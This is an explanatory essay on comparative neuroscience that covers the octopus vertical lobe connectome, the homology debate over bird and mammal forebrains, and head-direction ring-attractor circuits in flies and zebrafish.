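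Other models also show an advantage to having few inputs per cell. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* simulated a ball of cerebellar tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. The granule cell layer sped up learning when each cell had few inputs, but not when each had many. *Network structure within the cerebellar input layer enables lossless sparse encoding* found that few inputs work best for making activity sparse without losing information, and suggests this is why granule cells have kept about four dendrites since fish first appeared.

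The agreement between these models and anatomy is less impressive than it looks, because anatomists had counted the dendrites before theorists explained the number. The exact number also may not matter much. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that the best fraction of active cells depends on the task. A small number of inputs was enough for every task it considered, though sparsely wired networks did not quite match fully connected ones. In flies, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that one class of Kenyon cells combines fewer odour channels in one connectome than in another.

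Kenyon cells seem to control how many inputs they receive. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that when experimenters changed the ratio of input neurons to Kenyon cells, each Kenyon cell kept about the same number of claw-shaped input sites, and the input neurons made more or fewer terminals to match. The octopus offered a fairer test of the theory because nobody had yet traced the inputs to its middle cells.

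### Young's analogy with the octopus

The vertical lobe, at the top of the octopus brain, contains about 25 million neurons, about half of all the neurons in the central nervous system. The zoologist J. Z. Young and the microscopist E. G. Gray described its anatomy in the 1960s and 1970s. It looked like a simple expansion network. About 1.8 million axons from the neighbouring superior frontal lobe contact about 25 million amacrine cells, small neurons without a conventional output fibre. The amacrine cells converge on about 65,000 large cells that carry signals out of the lobe.

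In *Computation in the Learning System of Cephalopods*, Young (1991) compared circuits of this kind with the hippocampus, which helps mammals form memories. In both, incoming axons cross the branches of many cells, so each cell can respond to signals that arrive together. By 1995 Young had extended the comparison to the mushroom body, and later researchers added the cerebellum.

Lesions supported the idea that the vertical lobe is a learning centre. Young and colleagues trained octopuses to take a smooth ball and refuse a grooved one, rewarding them with food and punishing them with a small electric shock. Octopuses without a vertical lobe were less than half as accurate as intact ones. Only intact octopuses could still learn when the reward came 30 seconds after the ball had gone. Octopuses without the lobe also kept attacking crabs despite shocks, unless the shocks came at most five minutes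 apart.

When Young removed only part of the lobe, visual memory became less accurate in proportion to the amount removed. This suggests that the lobe spreads its work over many cells. An expansion network would do that, but so would many other circuits, and the result doesn't show whether the amacrine cells combine inputs.

### The connectome of the vertical lobe

In *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) used an electron microscope to image a block of tissue from one of the lobe's five lobules. The block measured 260 × 390 × 27 micrometres and was cut into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick. They traced 516 cells or parts of cells in the block, with a combined length of 12.8 centimetres, and marked 13,434 places where these received synapses.

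They found two kinds of amacrine cell. A simple amacrine cell has a single unbranched fibre, which typically receives its input at one swelling, which the researchers called a palm, that partly wraps around an axon terminal. They found 50 palms on the 56 simple cells that they could follow all the way through the layer of input axons, and every palm received input from exactly one axon.

Complex amacrine cells have branching dendrites with dozens to hundreds of synapses, of which 48% come from the input axons and 42% from simple cells. Earlier anatomists overlooked the complex cells, probably because they are rare and their branches resemble those of the large output cells.

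Bidel and colleagues classified 1,472 cell bodies by size and shape, and found that about 89.3% belonged to simple cells and 1.6% to complex cells. Applied to Young's total of 25 million cells, these percentages give about 22.3 million simple cells and 400,000 complex cells. Each input axon therefore reaches about 12 simple cells (22.3 million ÷ 1.8 million). The spacing of the contacts supports this figure, because terminals that contact simple cells occur about once every 100 micrometres, so 12 of them would take up about 1.2 millimetres of axon, roughly the length of the tract.

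In the cerebellum, each mossy fibre terminal also contacts about 12 granule cells, but each granule cell combines signals from about four terminals. In the octopus, the 12 simple cells that share an input axon receive signals from no other input axon. With one input each, the lobe's 22.3 million simple cells can be of only 1.8 million kinds. Two inputs each would allow about 1.6 trillion combinations, and four about 4 × 10²³, more than enough for every cell to be different.

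All the totals for the lobe are extrapolated from a small sample. The traced block is about 0.003 cubic millimetres, while the lobe measures about 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres, so the block is less than a ten-thousandth of a box that size. The block came from a single octopus weighing about 130 grams. A reviewer pointed out that Young might have counted cells in animals of a different size, and that the five lobules might differ in number of neurons or in wiring.

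The reviewers also asked Bidel and colleagues to revise a claim that the block represented all five lobules, since some lobules appear to contain cell types that others lack. The researchers replied that they had seen the same connection patterns in a much smaller block from another lobule, and that physiologists had recorded similar responses in all five. They accepted that the chemicals that modulate the circuit probably differ between lobules. The finding that each simple cell receives a single input is well supported within the block, but the evidence that it holds throughout the lobe is indirect.

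Even within the block, the connectome misses some communication between cells. Many fibres form few synapses but contain large packets, probably of modulators such as serotonin or dopamine. They presumably release these chemicals into the surrounding tissue, and a map of synapses cannot show which cells respond.

### What might replace the mixing of inputs

The borrowed explanation fails at its most important point, because each simple cell takes a single input and produces an output proportional to it. The cells therefore amount to 12 adjustable copies of each incoming signal. Before learning adjusts the copies, they add nothing to the dimension of the input. Even after learning, the 22.3 million cells can vary in at most 1.8 million independent ways, so they could not solve the problem of the poisonous plant on their own.

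Bidel and colleagues propose that learning adjusts the strength of one signal at each simple cell. The synapse between the input axon and the simple cell strengthens with use, so the octopus could learn to respond more strongly to a particular visual feature. Several hundred simple cells and a few complex cells run in a bundle towards the output cells. The researchers call this bundle an association module and suggest that it does the work of a single mixing cell in other animals. They think the 12 copies of a signal probably go to different modules. If so, the purpose of the copies could be to let learning change the signal's strength separately in each module.

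The module would still need a nonlinear step, because a sum of proportional signals is only another weighted sum. An early version of the paper described a module as computationally more elaborate than a single neuron, but the researchers removed this claim after a reviewer questioned whether it fit the linear responses of simple cells.

Complex cells might provide the missing step. They receive many inputs and probably inhibit the output cells, so a complex cell that fired only when two features were present could act as the cell with a weight of −2. Bidel and colleagues suggest a simpler role, in which complex cells measure the overall level of activity and subtract it from the output, which could help an octopus recognise the same object in bright and dim light. There are only 400,000 complex cells for 1.8 million input axons, so this pathway narrows, whereas an expansion network passes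 signals to a larger number of cells.

The mixing might instead happen before signals reach the vertical lobe. Young described the superior frontal lobe, where the input axons originate, as a matrix in which different signals already interact. If its cells respond to combinations of signals, the comparison with the mushroom body should have started there, one stage earlier.

The connectome does not yet show what the complex cells do. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, a 2025 follow-up, used the same block of tissue to sort them into five types by shape. The types also differ in their inputs. In the layer of input axons, "flag" cells, which have dense, bushy branches, receive 79% of their synapses from the axons and 19% from simple cells. "Very narrow" cells receive 27% from the axons and 63% from simple cells. Some complex cells may therefore monitor the incoming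 signals, while others monitor them after learning has adjusted them.

The reviewers found the diversity of complex cells valuable but questioned how well the evidence supports the five types. Of the 53 complex cells, 18 did not fit any type, perhaps because the block is so thin that many of their branches were cut off. One reviewer noted that no one had directly confirmed that the five types release GABA, as their proposed inhibitory role requires. The follow-up also suggested that the adult lobe produces new neurons, based on a cluster of cells that look immature. A reviewer called this only an initial hint because the researchers had not found any cells dividing.

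### Octopus and cuttlefish

Cuttlefish are fairly close relatives of octopuses and also have a vertical lobe. In *Alternative sites of synaptic plasticity* (2011), Tal Shomrat and colleagues described the same layout in both animals, with three types of neuron, but found that different synapses change with use. In the octopus, the synapses from the input axons to the amacrine cells change. In the cuttlefish, the synapses from the amacrine cells to the output cells change, as do those from Kenyon cells to output neurons in insects.

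The two arrangements can still perform the same computation, because the amacrine cells respond linearly. Suppose a signal of strength 3 passes through a synapse that multiplies it by 2, and then through one that multiplies it by 1. The output is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and doubling the strength of either synapse raises it to 12. The two changes would not be equivalent if the cell between the synapses had a threshold of 8. Doubling the first synapse would raise the cell's input from 6 to 12 and make it fire, but doubling the second would have no effect, because the cell's input would stay at 6, below the threshold.

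Shomrat and colleagues conclude that evolution selects for the computation rather than the particular properties of the network. Their result shows that the two circuits can compute the same thing, but not that they do. The match in layout is also less certain than it was in 2011. Bidel and colleagues have since found complex cells in the octopus, and Young had already remarked that the cuttlefish's vertical lobe has "a rather different structure".

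The octopus and cuttlefish lobes are homologous, but a researcher who relied on the octopus finding to locate the changeable synapse in a cuttlefish would have looked in the wrong place. A later section describes experiments on other circuits that differ even though they produce the same behaviour.

### How octopus synapses strengthen

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense activity. In *A Learning and Memory Area in the Octopus Brain*, Hochner, Brown and colleagues (2003) recorded LTP at glutamate synapses in slices of the vertical lobe. They found it similar to LTP in vertebrates and attributed the similarity to convergent evolution. In *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008) found that octopuses need LTP to acquire long-term memories, for example of a target that they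 should not attack.

The molecular machinery differs from the textbook example in mammals, the synapses on hippocampal neurons called CA1 cells. The receiving cell in that example has NMDA receptors, channels that open only when glutamate arrives while the cell is already strongly excited. The receptors therefore detect when several inputs are active together, and this triggers the process that strengthens the synapse.

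LTP in the octopus does not depend on NMDA receptors, and the input axon strengthens the synapse by releasing more glutamate. In the proposed mechanism, strong activity switches on the enzyme that makes nitric oxide in the simple cell. Nitric oxide is a gas that diffuses easily between cells, so it can travel back to the axon terminal, where it increases glutamate release. Nitric oxide also reactivates the enzyme that produces it, which could keep the synapse strong for a long time.

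The connectome makes part of this mechanism more plausible. The palm partly wraps around the terminal, so the nitric oxide should mainly affect the synapse that was active. Bidel and colleagues also suggest how the lobe could associate signals without NMDA receptors. When neighbouring simple cells in a bundle are active together, their nitric oxide may build up and help switch on the enzyme in each cell. This remains a hypothesis because a map of synapses cannot show where the gas goes.

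How much octopus LTP differs from mammalian LTP depends on which mammalian synapse it is compared with. Mossy fibres in the hippocampus, which are separate from those in the cerebellum, form synapses on pyramidal cells that also strengthen without NMDA receptors, through changes in transmitter release. Their terminals are large, like those that contact simple cells in the octopus. In mammals too, nitric oxide can carry signals from the receiving neuron back to the sending one. *Nitric oxide acts directly in the presynaptic neuron to produce long-term potentiation* (1996) tested this in cultured hippocampal neurons, where experimenters could reach both sides of a synapse. They removed nitric oxide with one substance, blocked its production with another, and used ultraviolet light to release it from a third, and concluded that it acts in the sending neuron.

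Serotonin reinforces LTP in the octopus's vertical lobe, and it also increases transmitter release in the defensive reflex of the sea slug *Aplysia*. Both animals are molluscs, and Bidel and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that molluscs have conserved the mechanism.

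## Bird and mammal forebrains, compared by genes and development

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor far more recently than either did with octopuses or insects, so any similarity between their brains is more likely to be inherited. Their forebrains look very different, though. Mammals have a neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that supports reasoning and, in humans, language, whereas birds have clusters of neurons without neat layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, neuroanatomists a century ago concluded from this that birds live mostly by reflex. Later work showed that ravens plan ahead and that chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds.

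### Karten's circuits and Puelles's embryos

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain in all vertebrates, and in mammals it includes the neocortex. Much of the bird's pallium is a mass of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the DVR's connections in pigeons and found a circuit like that of the neocortex. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor.

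A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and reached the opposite conclusion. The neocortex grows from the dorsal region of the embryonic pallium, but most of the DVR grows from the ventral region, which in mammals mainly produces part of the amygdala and the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells. The neocortex's counterpart by embryonic origin is the bird's hyperpallium, which lies above the DVR and has a similar circuit.

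| Role in the circuit | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Combines signals | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Sends signals out | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

Both arguments have a weakness. Similar circuits can evolve separately, as the motion detectors of flies and mice probably did. Puelles's argument depends on matching embryonic regions correctly between species, but researchers still debate how many regions the pallium has and which ones correspond, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*.

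### How genes and embryos bear on ancestry

Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but each type uses only some of them. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in thousands of individual cells, and software groups cells with similar counts into types.

Researchers compare cell types between species using genes that both species inherited from their common ancestor. One method divides a gene's activity in one cell type by its average activity across all cell types in that species. If a gene's activity is 8 in one chicken cell type and its average is 2, its score is 4. If its activity is 40 in a mouse cell type and its average is 10, it also scores 4, so the result doesn't depend on how much RNA each experiment captured. Two cell types are similar if many genes score high in both or low in both. That similarity may be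 inherited, but unrelated cells can also come to use the same genes because they do similar work.

Birthdating shows when neurons form. Researchers inject an embryo with EdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their new DNA. Cells that divide for the last time soon afterwards keep the label, while cells that continue to divide dilute it. Injections on different days reveal the order in which neurons form. Embryonic tracing shows where neurons come from. Researchers mark dividing cells in one region and later look for their descendants.

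If two structures develop in the same region and in the same order, they probably inherited a common developmental programme. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because development can evolve while the adult structure stays much the same.

Before single-cell methods, researchers compared a few genes at a time, with mixed results. In *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, Suzuki and Hirata (2014) noted that some neurons in the chicken pallium express counterparts of genes typical of particular neocortical layers. But *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* tested six genes typical of layers 5 and 6, and only two had expression patterns that fit the connections of the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR).

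### Similar circuits that develop differently

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared many more genes. In one of them (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues also determined when neurons formed in chicks and geckos, and compared the order with that in mice.

In the mouse's neocortical circuit, output neurons form first and the combining neurons of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive visual signals from the thalamus form first, and the last neurons to form at the same level of the brain do not join the sensory circuit. In the hyperpallium, neurons that formed on the sixth and eighth days settled in all three parts of the circuit, so their birth date did not predict their role. The hyperpallium therefore develops differently from the neocortex, even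 though both grow from the dorsal pallium.

Geckos have two such circuits. Their DVR develops in the same order as the chick's, but the output neurons in their dorsal cortex form first, as in mice. This makes the reptile's dorsal cortex a better candidate for homology with the neocortex than either of the bird's circuits. However, the result comes from only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

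The dividing cells also differ in which neurons they produce. A single dividing cell in a mouse embryo can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the neocortical circuit. In chicks, dividing cells produced neurons either for the first two parts of the DVR circuit or for the third, according to tracing experiments cited by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, including those in *Absence of Tangentially Migrating Glutamatergic Neurons in the Developing Avian Brain* (García-Moreno, Anderton and colleagues, 2018).

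Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then sequenced RNA from 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. When they pooled equal numbers from each species, the excitatory neurons fell into six groups, four of which came almost entirely from one species. All four groups of inhibitory neurons contained neurons from both species. Only one type of chick excitatory neuron clearly resembled any in the mouse. It lay mainly in the mesopallium, a part of the DVR that grows from the lateral pallium, and resembled mouse neurons in the deep layers of the cortex and around the claustrum, a thin sheet beneath the cortex.

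The researchers also simulated networks of neurons mathematically, adding neurons in the order observed in each species. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity, which the researchers interpret as a sign that similar constraints shaped both circuits. The similarity is weak evidence of convergence, because the simulated networks had random connections within and between regions and no sensory task to perform.

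### Cell types in the adult and embryonic chicken

The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), compared cell types across the whole pallium of chickens, mice and reptiles. In an April 2024 preprint, Zaremba and colleagues describe data from 91,829 adult chicken cells. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory cell types matched mouse types by three separate methods.

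But the numbers and locations of these inhibitory neurons had changed. One major group is common in the mammalian pallium but makes up only about 6% of the chicken's inhibitory neurons. Another type resembles neurons in one small part of the mouse's amygdala but is spread throughout the chicken's pallium.

Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus were well conserved, but most other excitatory neurons had diverged. If Karten was right about common descent, the neurons that receive sensory signals in the DVR should resemble those in layer 4 of the neocortex. Instead, they were most similar to neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which also grows from the ventral pallium, and this favours Puelles's view.

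Many neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium use nearly the same genes, even though the two areas grow from different embryonic regions and tracing had found no migration of neurons between them. To find out when the similarity arises, Zaremba and colleagues sequenced 142,429 cells from embryos at eight stages. The two groups were distinct for most of development and began to converge only late. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, a 2013 review, had already raised the possibility that separate regions independently recruit similar genetic programmes. If two groups of neurons can converge within one chicken, a match between an adult chicken cell and an adult mouse cell could also be due to convergence rather than shared ancestry.

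### Conserved regulatory DNA

The third study compared the DNA that controls genes. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity when proteins called transcription factors bind to it. Different cell types use enhancers with different combinations of binding sites. These sites can survive over evolutionary time while the rest of the enhancer's sequence changes greatly, so comparing the DNA of two species letter by letter can miss the similarity.

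In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained separate neural networks on chicken, mouse and human data to predict, from a DNA sequence alone, which type of brain cell uses it. They then gave each network sequences from the other species. If a network trained only on mice assigns a chicken sequence to the right cell type, the two species probably share the relevant binding sites.

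The networks matched inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells well between species, but excitatory neurons mostly had several partial matches. The strongest of these linked the chicken's mesopallium with deep layers of the neocortex, and its nidopallium and hyperpallium with upper layers and the piriform cortex.

In the preprint, Hecker and colleagues tested some of these predictions in living mice. They attached chicken enhancers to a gene for a fluorescent protein and delivered them to the brain with a virus. An enhancer from the nidopallium and hyperpallium made neurons glow in layers 2 and 3 and in the piriform cortex, as predicted. One from the mesopallium produced a faint glow in the deep layers, also as predicted. It also produced a strong glow in the hippocampus and thalamus, which may be a side effect of the virus. Mouse neurons can therefore use at least some chicken regulatory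 DNA, though two enhancers are a small sample of those that excitatory neurons use.

These matches fit neither older account. The mesopallium's connections resemble those of the neocortex's upper layers, because neither sends signals out of the forebrain, but its enhancers resemble those of the deep layers. Puelles's scheme gives no reason to expect neurons in the nidopallium to resemble any in the neocortex.

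### Why experts still disagree

Quanta Magazine asked three researchers whether the studies supported Puelles's ideas or Karten's. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development, said Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a former postdoctoral researcher in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led one of the studies and co-led another, said both were right.

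The disagreement exists partly because Karten made two claims. His observation that bird and mammal circuits are alike has held up well, but his inference that both groups inherited the circuit is now doubtful.

The other reason is that researchers use different tests of homology. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues require homologous neurons to share a developmental history, and treat neurons with similar gene activity but different origins as convergent. By that standard, their birthdating results are strong evidence against homology. A researcher who thinks an inherited circuit can survive large changes in how it develops would find them less decisive. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out homology.

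Their best argument for the standard is that the cerebellum develops in the same order in mammals, birds and reptiles. A circuit can evidently keep its order of development for more than 300 million years, although one example doesn't show that every inherited circuit does. They also point out that no one has described such a three-part circuit in amphibians, and that a proposed one in fish did not hold up.

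Conclusions about the mesopallium depend heavily on whether one compares gene activity or developmental origin. In their preprint, Zaremba and colleagues called its neurons homologous to those in the deep layers of the neocortex, but in the abstract of the published paper they described only the neurons' gene activity as "akin". The case for homology with the claustrum is stronger, because the claustrum and the mesopallium both seem to grow from the lateral pallium, while the deep layers of the neocortex grow mainly from other regions.

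In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the birthdating study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately from homologous forelimbs. Similarly, the pallium and its inhibitory neurons are homologous in birds and mammals, even if the sensory circuits within the pallium are not.

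### The central complex and the basal ganglia

Strausfeld and Hirth proposed a deep homology between the insect central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that help to select and start movements. Their proposal concerns a much older ancestor than the one birds and mammals share. *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include Strausfeld and Hirth, cites similarities in the genes that build the two structures, in how they process information and in their disorders.

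The human gene OTX2 restores brain formation in fly embryos that lack their own version, and the fly gene can replace its counterparts in the developing head of a mouse. These experiments show that the gene has kept its ability to start a developmental programme. But the rescued fly grows a fly's brain, just as the mouse version of Pax6 produces a fly's eye when it is activated in a fly, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the resulting circuits are homologous.

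The central complex and the basal ganglia share only some functions. The central complex contains the fly's compass, described in the next section, but most of the comparable cells in rodents lie outside the basal ganglia.

Bridi and colleagues applied the same approach to a different pair of structures. In vertebrate embryos, the boundary between the midbrain and hindbrain gives rise to the cerebellum and the tectum, which help to control balance and movement. The genes active at this boundary have counterparts that are active at a boundary in fly embryos. The researchers traced cells from the fly boundary into the adult and found them in a centre that processes sound, gravity and touch. When they blocked the output of various groups of neurons there, most of the affected flies were worse at righting themselves and climbing after being shaken to the bottom of a tube.

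The match between flies and vertebrates is incomplete. In vertebrates, a signalling protein called FGF8 organises the tissue around the boundary. Flies need similar proteins to maintain their boundary, but producing one of them in extra places had no detectable effect, so the proteins do not seem to organise the region. No one had traced the vertebrate boundary to specific circuits, so Bridi and colleagues could not compare the wiring. They compared behaviour instead, but damage to many different circuits could cause trouble with climbing.

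A structure's closest match in another brain can also depend on whether we compare genes or wiring. The previous section compared the insect's mushroom body with the cerebellum because both are expansion networks. Bridi and colleagues instead relate the mushroom body to the hippocampus, and the region that produces the cerebellum to the fly's centre for balance. If they are right, the mushroom body and the cerebellum resemble each other through convergent evolution.

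Genetic similarities between insect and mammal forebrains could mean either that each lineage modified a single ancestral brain or that several brains evolved independently. An ancestor could have used these genes to lay out the regions of a simple nervous system long before the insect central complex or the mammalian basal ganglia existed. The shared genes therefore make a common developmental programme plausible, but they do not establish that the ancestor had a circuit from which both structures descend.

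### What shared genes imply about function

The retina is a good place to test how far shared genes predict function because, as The Transmitter notes, researchers can link the genes of many retinal cell types to the cells' shapes and responses. In the comparison of 17 species described earlier, retinas differed mainly in the proportions of their cell types, with the largest differences among ganglion cells.

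The proportions of cell types can matter a great deal to whether a finding transfers. Suppose two animals have the same two types of retinal ganglion cell, one for fine detail and one for motion. In the first animal 90% of the cells signal detail, and in the second 90% signal motion. Each type has a genetic match in the other animal, so a finding about how either type responds might well transfer, but a finding about what information the retina mainly sends to the brain would not.

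Even a finding about a single cell type may transfer only partly to another species. Mice and rabbits both have starburst cells, but the cells' inputs are arranged differently. In the pallium, chicken mesopallial neurons share much of their gene activity with mouse neurons that send signals to the thalamus, but the chicken neurons connect mainly within the forebrain. A later section covers the genes that songbirds' song areas share with human speech areas, where the same caution applies.

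Similar function does not require similar genes either. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types". A researcher who wants to carry a finding about an inhibitory neuron from mice to chickens therefore has good reason to expect its molecular properties to be similar in both animals. But the researcher would need to trace the neuron's connections and record its activity before assuming that it does the same job.

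## Head-direction cells in flies, fish and rodents, compared by recording and theory

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire fastest when an animal faces a particular way. In most vertebrates, researchers can record from these cells but cannot yet trace their connections. In the 1990s, theorists worked out how a network of head-direction cells could act as a compass in rats, and experimenters later found such a network in the fruit fly. *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish* (Mei, Lavian and colleagues, 2026) then used the fly to check a test for the same kind of network in fish.

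### How a ring of neurons stores a direction

James Ranck discovered head-direction cells in rats in the 1980s. Jeffrey Taube first described them in detail in two 1990 papers with Ranck, according to *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space*. One cell might fire whenever the rat's head points southwest, wherever the rat is standing. Other cells fire for other directions, and together they cover the full circle.

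The cells keep signalling direction in darkness, so the brain must store the heading and update it as the animal turns. The brain tracks turning using the balance organs of the inner ear, the motion of the scene across the eyes, and its own commands to the muscles. Small errors add up, so the stored heading drifts until a landmark corrects it.

The usual explanation is a ring attractor, a network whose activity settles into one bump on a ring, and the bump's position stores an angle. The ring orders the cells by preferred direction, but they need not lie in a circle in the brain. Cells with similar preferences excite each other, which keeps the bump going without outside input. Cells with very different preferences inhibit each other, and *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) explains that this inhibition stops the bump from spreading around the whole ring.

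Suppose eight cells in a ring represent directions 45 degrees apart. Each active cell adds 1 to its own input and to that of its two neighbours, and subtracts 1 from the input of the other five. A cell is active when its total input is at least 1. If the cells for −45, 0 and 45 degrees are active, the middle one receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the other two receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so all three stay active. The cells at −90 and 90 degrees receive 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and stay silent. A single active cell activates its two neighbours, and a group of five adjacent active cells loses the two at its ends, so both end up as groups of three. The sums are the same everywhere on the ring, so the network can store any of eight headings. A network with more cells can store headings more finely.

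### Two ways to move the bump

The activity in the compass ring also has to move when the animal turns. In the mid-1990s, William Skaggs and colleagues proposed that the brain does this with two extra rings of "shifter" cells, one for clockwise turns and one for counterclockwise turns. In their model, compass cells excite the shifter cells for the same heading, and each shifter cell sends its output to the compass ring one step further round in the direction of the turn.

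In the example, angles increase counterclockwise. When the animal is still, each shifter cell at the bump's position adds 1 to the compass cell one step over, so the silent cells on either side of the bump receive −1 + 1 = 0, too little to activate them. During a counterclockwise turn, each counterclockwise shifter cell adds 2 and each clockwise one adds nothing. The cell at 90 degrees now receives −1 + 2 = 1 and becomes active. It inhibits the cell at −45 degrees, whose input drops to 0, so the bump moves one step. Xiaohui Xie and colleagues showed in 2002 that the two shifter rings can also work without a separate compass ring.

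Kechen Zhang proposed in 1996 that a single ring is enough to move the bump if turning changes the strength of its synapses. Suppose a counterclockwise turn raises the weight of each cell's synapse onto its counterclockwise neighbour from 1 to 3. The cell at 90 degrees then receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the bump moves as it did with shifter cells.

Zhang's general rule is

W(θ) = W₀(θ) − τω × dW₀/dθ

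where θ is the difference between two cells' preferred directions, W₀ is the strength of the synapse between them when the animal is still, ω is the turning velocity and τ is the time a cell takes to respond. When τω is small, this is nearly the same as rotating the whole pattern of connections by an angle of τω. If τ is 20 milliseconds and the animal turns at 180 degrees per second, the pattern rotates by 3.6 degrees, which is how far the animal turns in 20 milliseconds. Each cell therefore excites the cells where the bump should be a moment later. *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network* used the rule to move a bump in a simulated ring of 500 cells.

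The models predict different firing in single cells. A shifter network works only if some head-direction cells fire more when the animal turns one way than when it turns the other, whereas in Zhang's original model a cell's firing depends on heading alone.

### A theory for rats, confirmed in flies

For two decades, researchers could not compare either model with the wiring of a real head-direction circuit. Recordings from rats and mice were consistent with a ring attractor, but Noorman and colleagues (2024) note in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that nobody had been able to measure the connections between mammalian head-direction cells.

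In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found the bump in fruit flies by imaging calcium in EPG neurons, whose branches fill the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the central complex. As a fly walked on a ball floating on air, one patch of activity moved around the doughnut and tracked the fly's heading. The bump persisted in darkness and still followed the fly's turns.

A visible bump does not prove that a circuit is a ring attractor, however. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes a model in which the relative timing of two pairs of oscillators stores the heading. Over short periods, its bump looks identical to a ring attractor's. The case for a ring attractor in flies therefore depends on further work by Sung Soo Kim and colleagues, who in 2017 tested different types and found that one with local excitation and uniform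 inhibition best matched how the bump behaved.

The fly also has shifter cells. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, recorded from neurons, now called PEN cells, that respond to both heading and turning. PEN cells on one side of the brain respond more strongly to clockwise turns, and those on the other side respond more strongly to counterclockwise turns. Each contacts the ellipsoid body one step away from the EPG cells that excite it, as Skaggs's model requires. Jonathan Green and colleagues reported in the same year that blocking these cells impaired the updating of the compass. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, concluded that both the fly's neural activity and its wiring match the design with two offset rings. They added that the circuit might also help to track position in two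 dimensions, which the model does not describe.

*Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) trained artificial neural networks to keep track of heading, and the networks developed both compass units and shifter units. This suggests that shifter cells are not unique to flies. Removing the connections from the clockwise shifters impaired clockwise rotation of the bump and sped up counterclockwise rotation. The task may therefore favour this solution, at least in networks trained this way.

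### A single ring in the zebrafish

Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found a heading-direction circuit in larval zebrafish, vertebrates small and transparent enough to image. They held the heads of 31 larvae still, left their tails free, and recorded from neurons in the anterior hindbrain that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA. In each fish, a group of about 50 to 100 cells carried a single bump of activity.

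The fish could not turn, so the researchers calculated the heading it would have had from its tail movements. Leftward swims moved the bump clockwise, and rightward swims moved it counterclockwise. A bump that rotates opposite to the animal's turn keeps pointing the same way in the outside world, like a compass needle. A single turning swim moved the bump by about 47 degrees, similar to the turn a freely swimming larva makes. Between swims, the bump stayed in place for tens of seconds. Over five-minute stretches, the median correlation between bump position and calculated heading was −0.72, negative because the two rotate in opposite directions.

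Petrucco and colleagues also traced 19 neurons from this region with an electron microscope. The neurons branch into the interpeduncular nucleus below, where each is well placed to inhibit cells that prefer the opposite direction. This arrangement fits the long-range inhibition of a ring attractor.

Later work contradicted one of the two reported differences between the fish and the fly. In 2023, the fish's bump seemed unaffected by what the fish saw, though Petrucco and colleagues warned that their visual scenes might have been unsuitable. Tanaka and Portugues (2026) tested this again in *Plastic landmark anchoring in zebrafish compass neurons* by surrounding larvae with a panoramic virtual scene. According to a summary by SyNergy (2026), a Munich research cluster, landmarks do anchor the fish's compass, and stable anchoring requires a pathway from the habenula, a region further forward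 in the brain.

The fly and the fish also differed in anatomy. The fly's compass cells and its two sets of shifter cells are in separate places, whereas the fish seemed to have only one ring, which suited Zhang's model. Both animals also have synapses from one axon onto another, which could adjust the strength of a connection in the way the model requires. Flies use these synapses to tie the compass to landmarks. Mei and colleagues therefore first hypothesized that turning signals move the fish's bump by changing the strength of synapses.

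### A test checked on the fly

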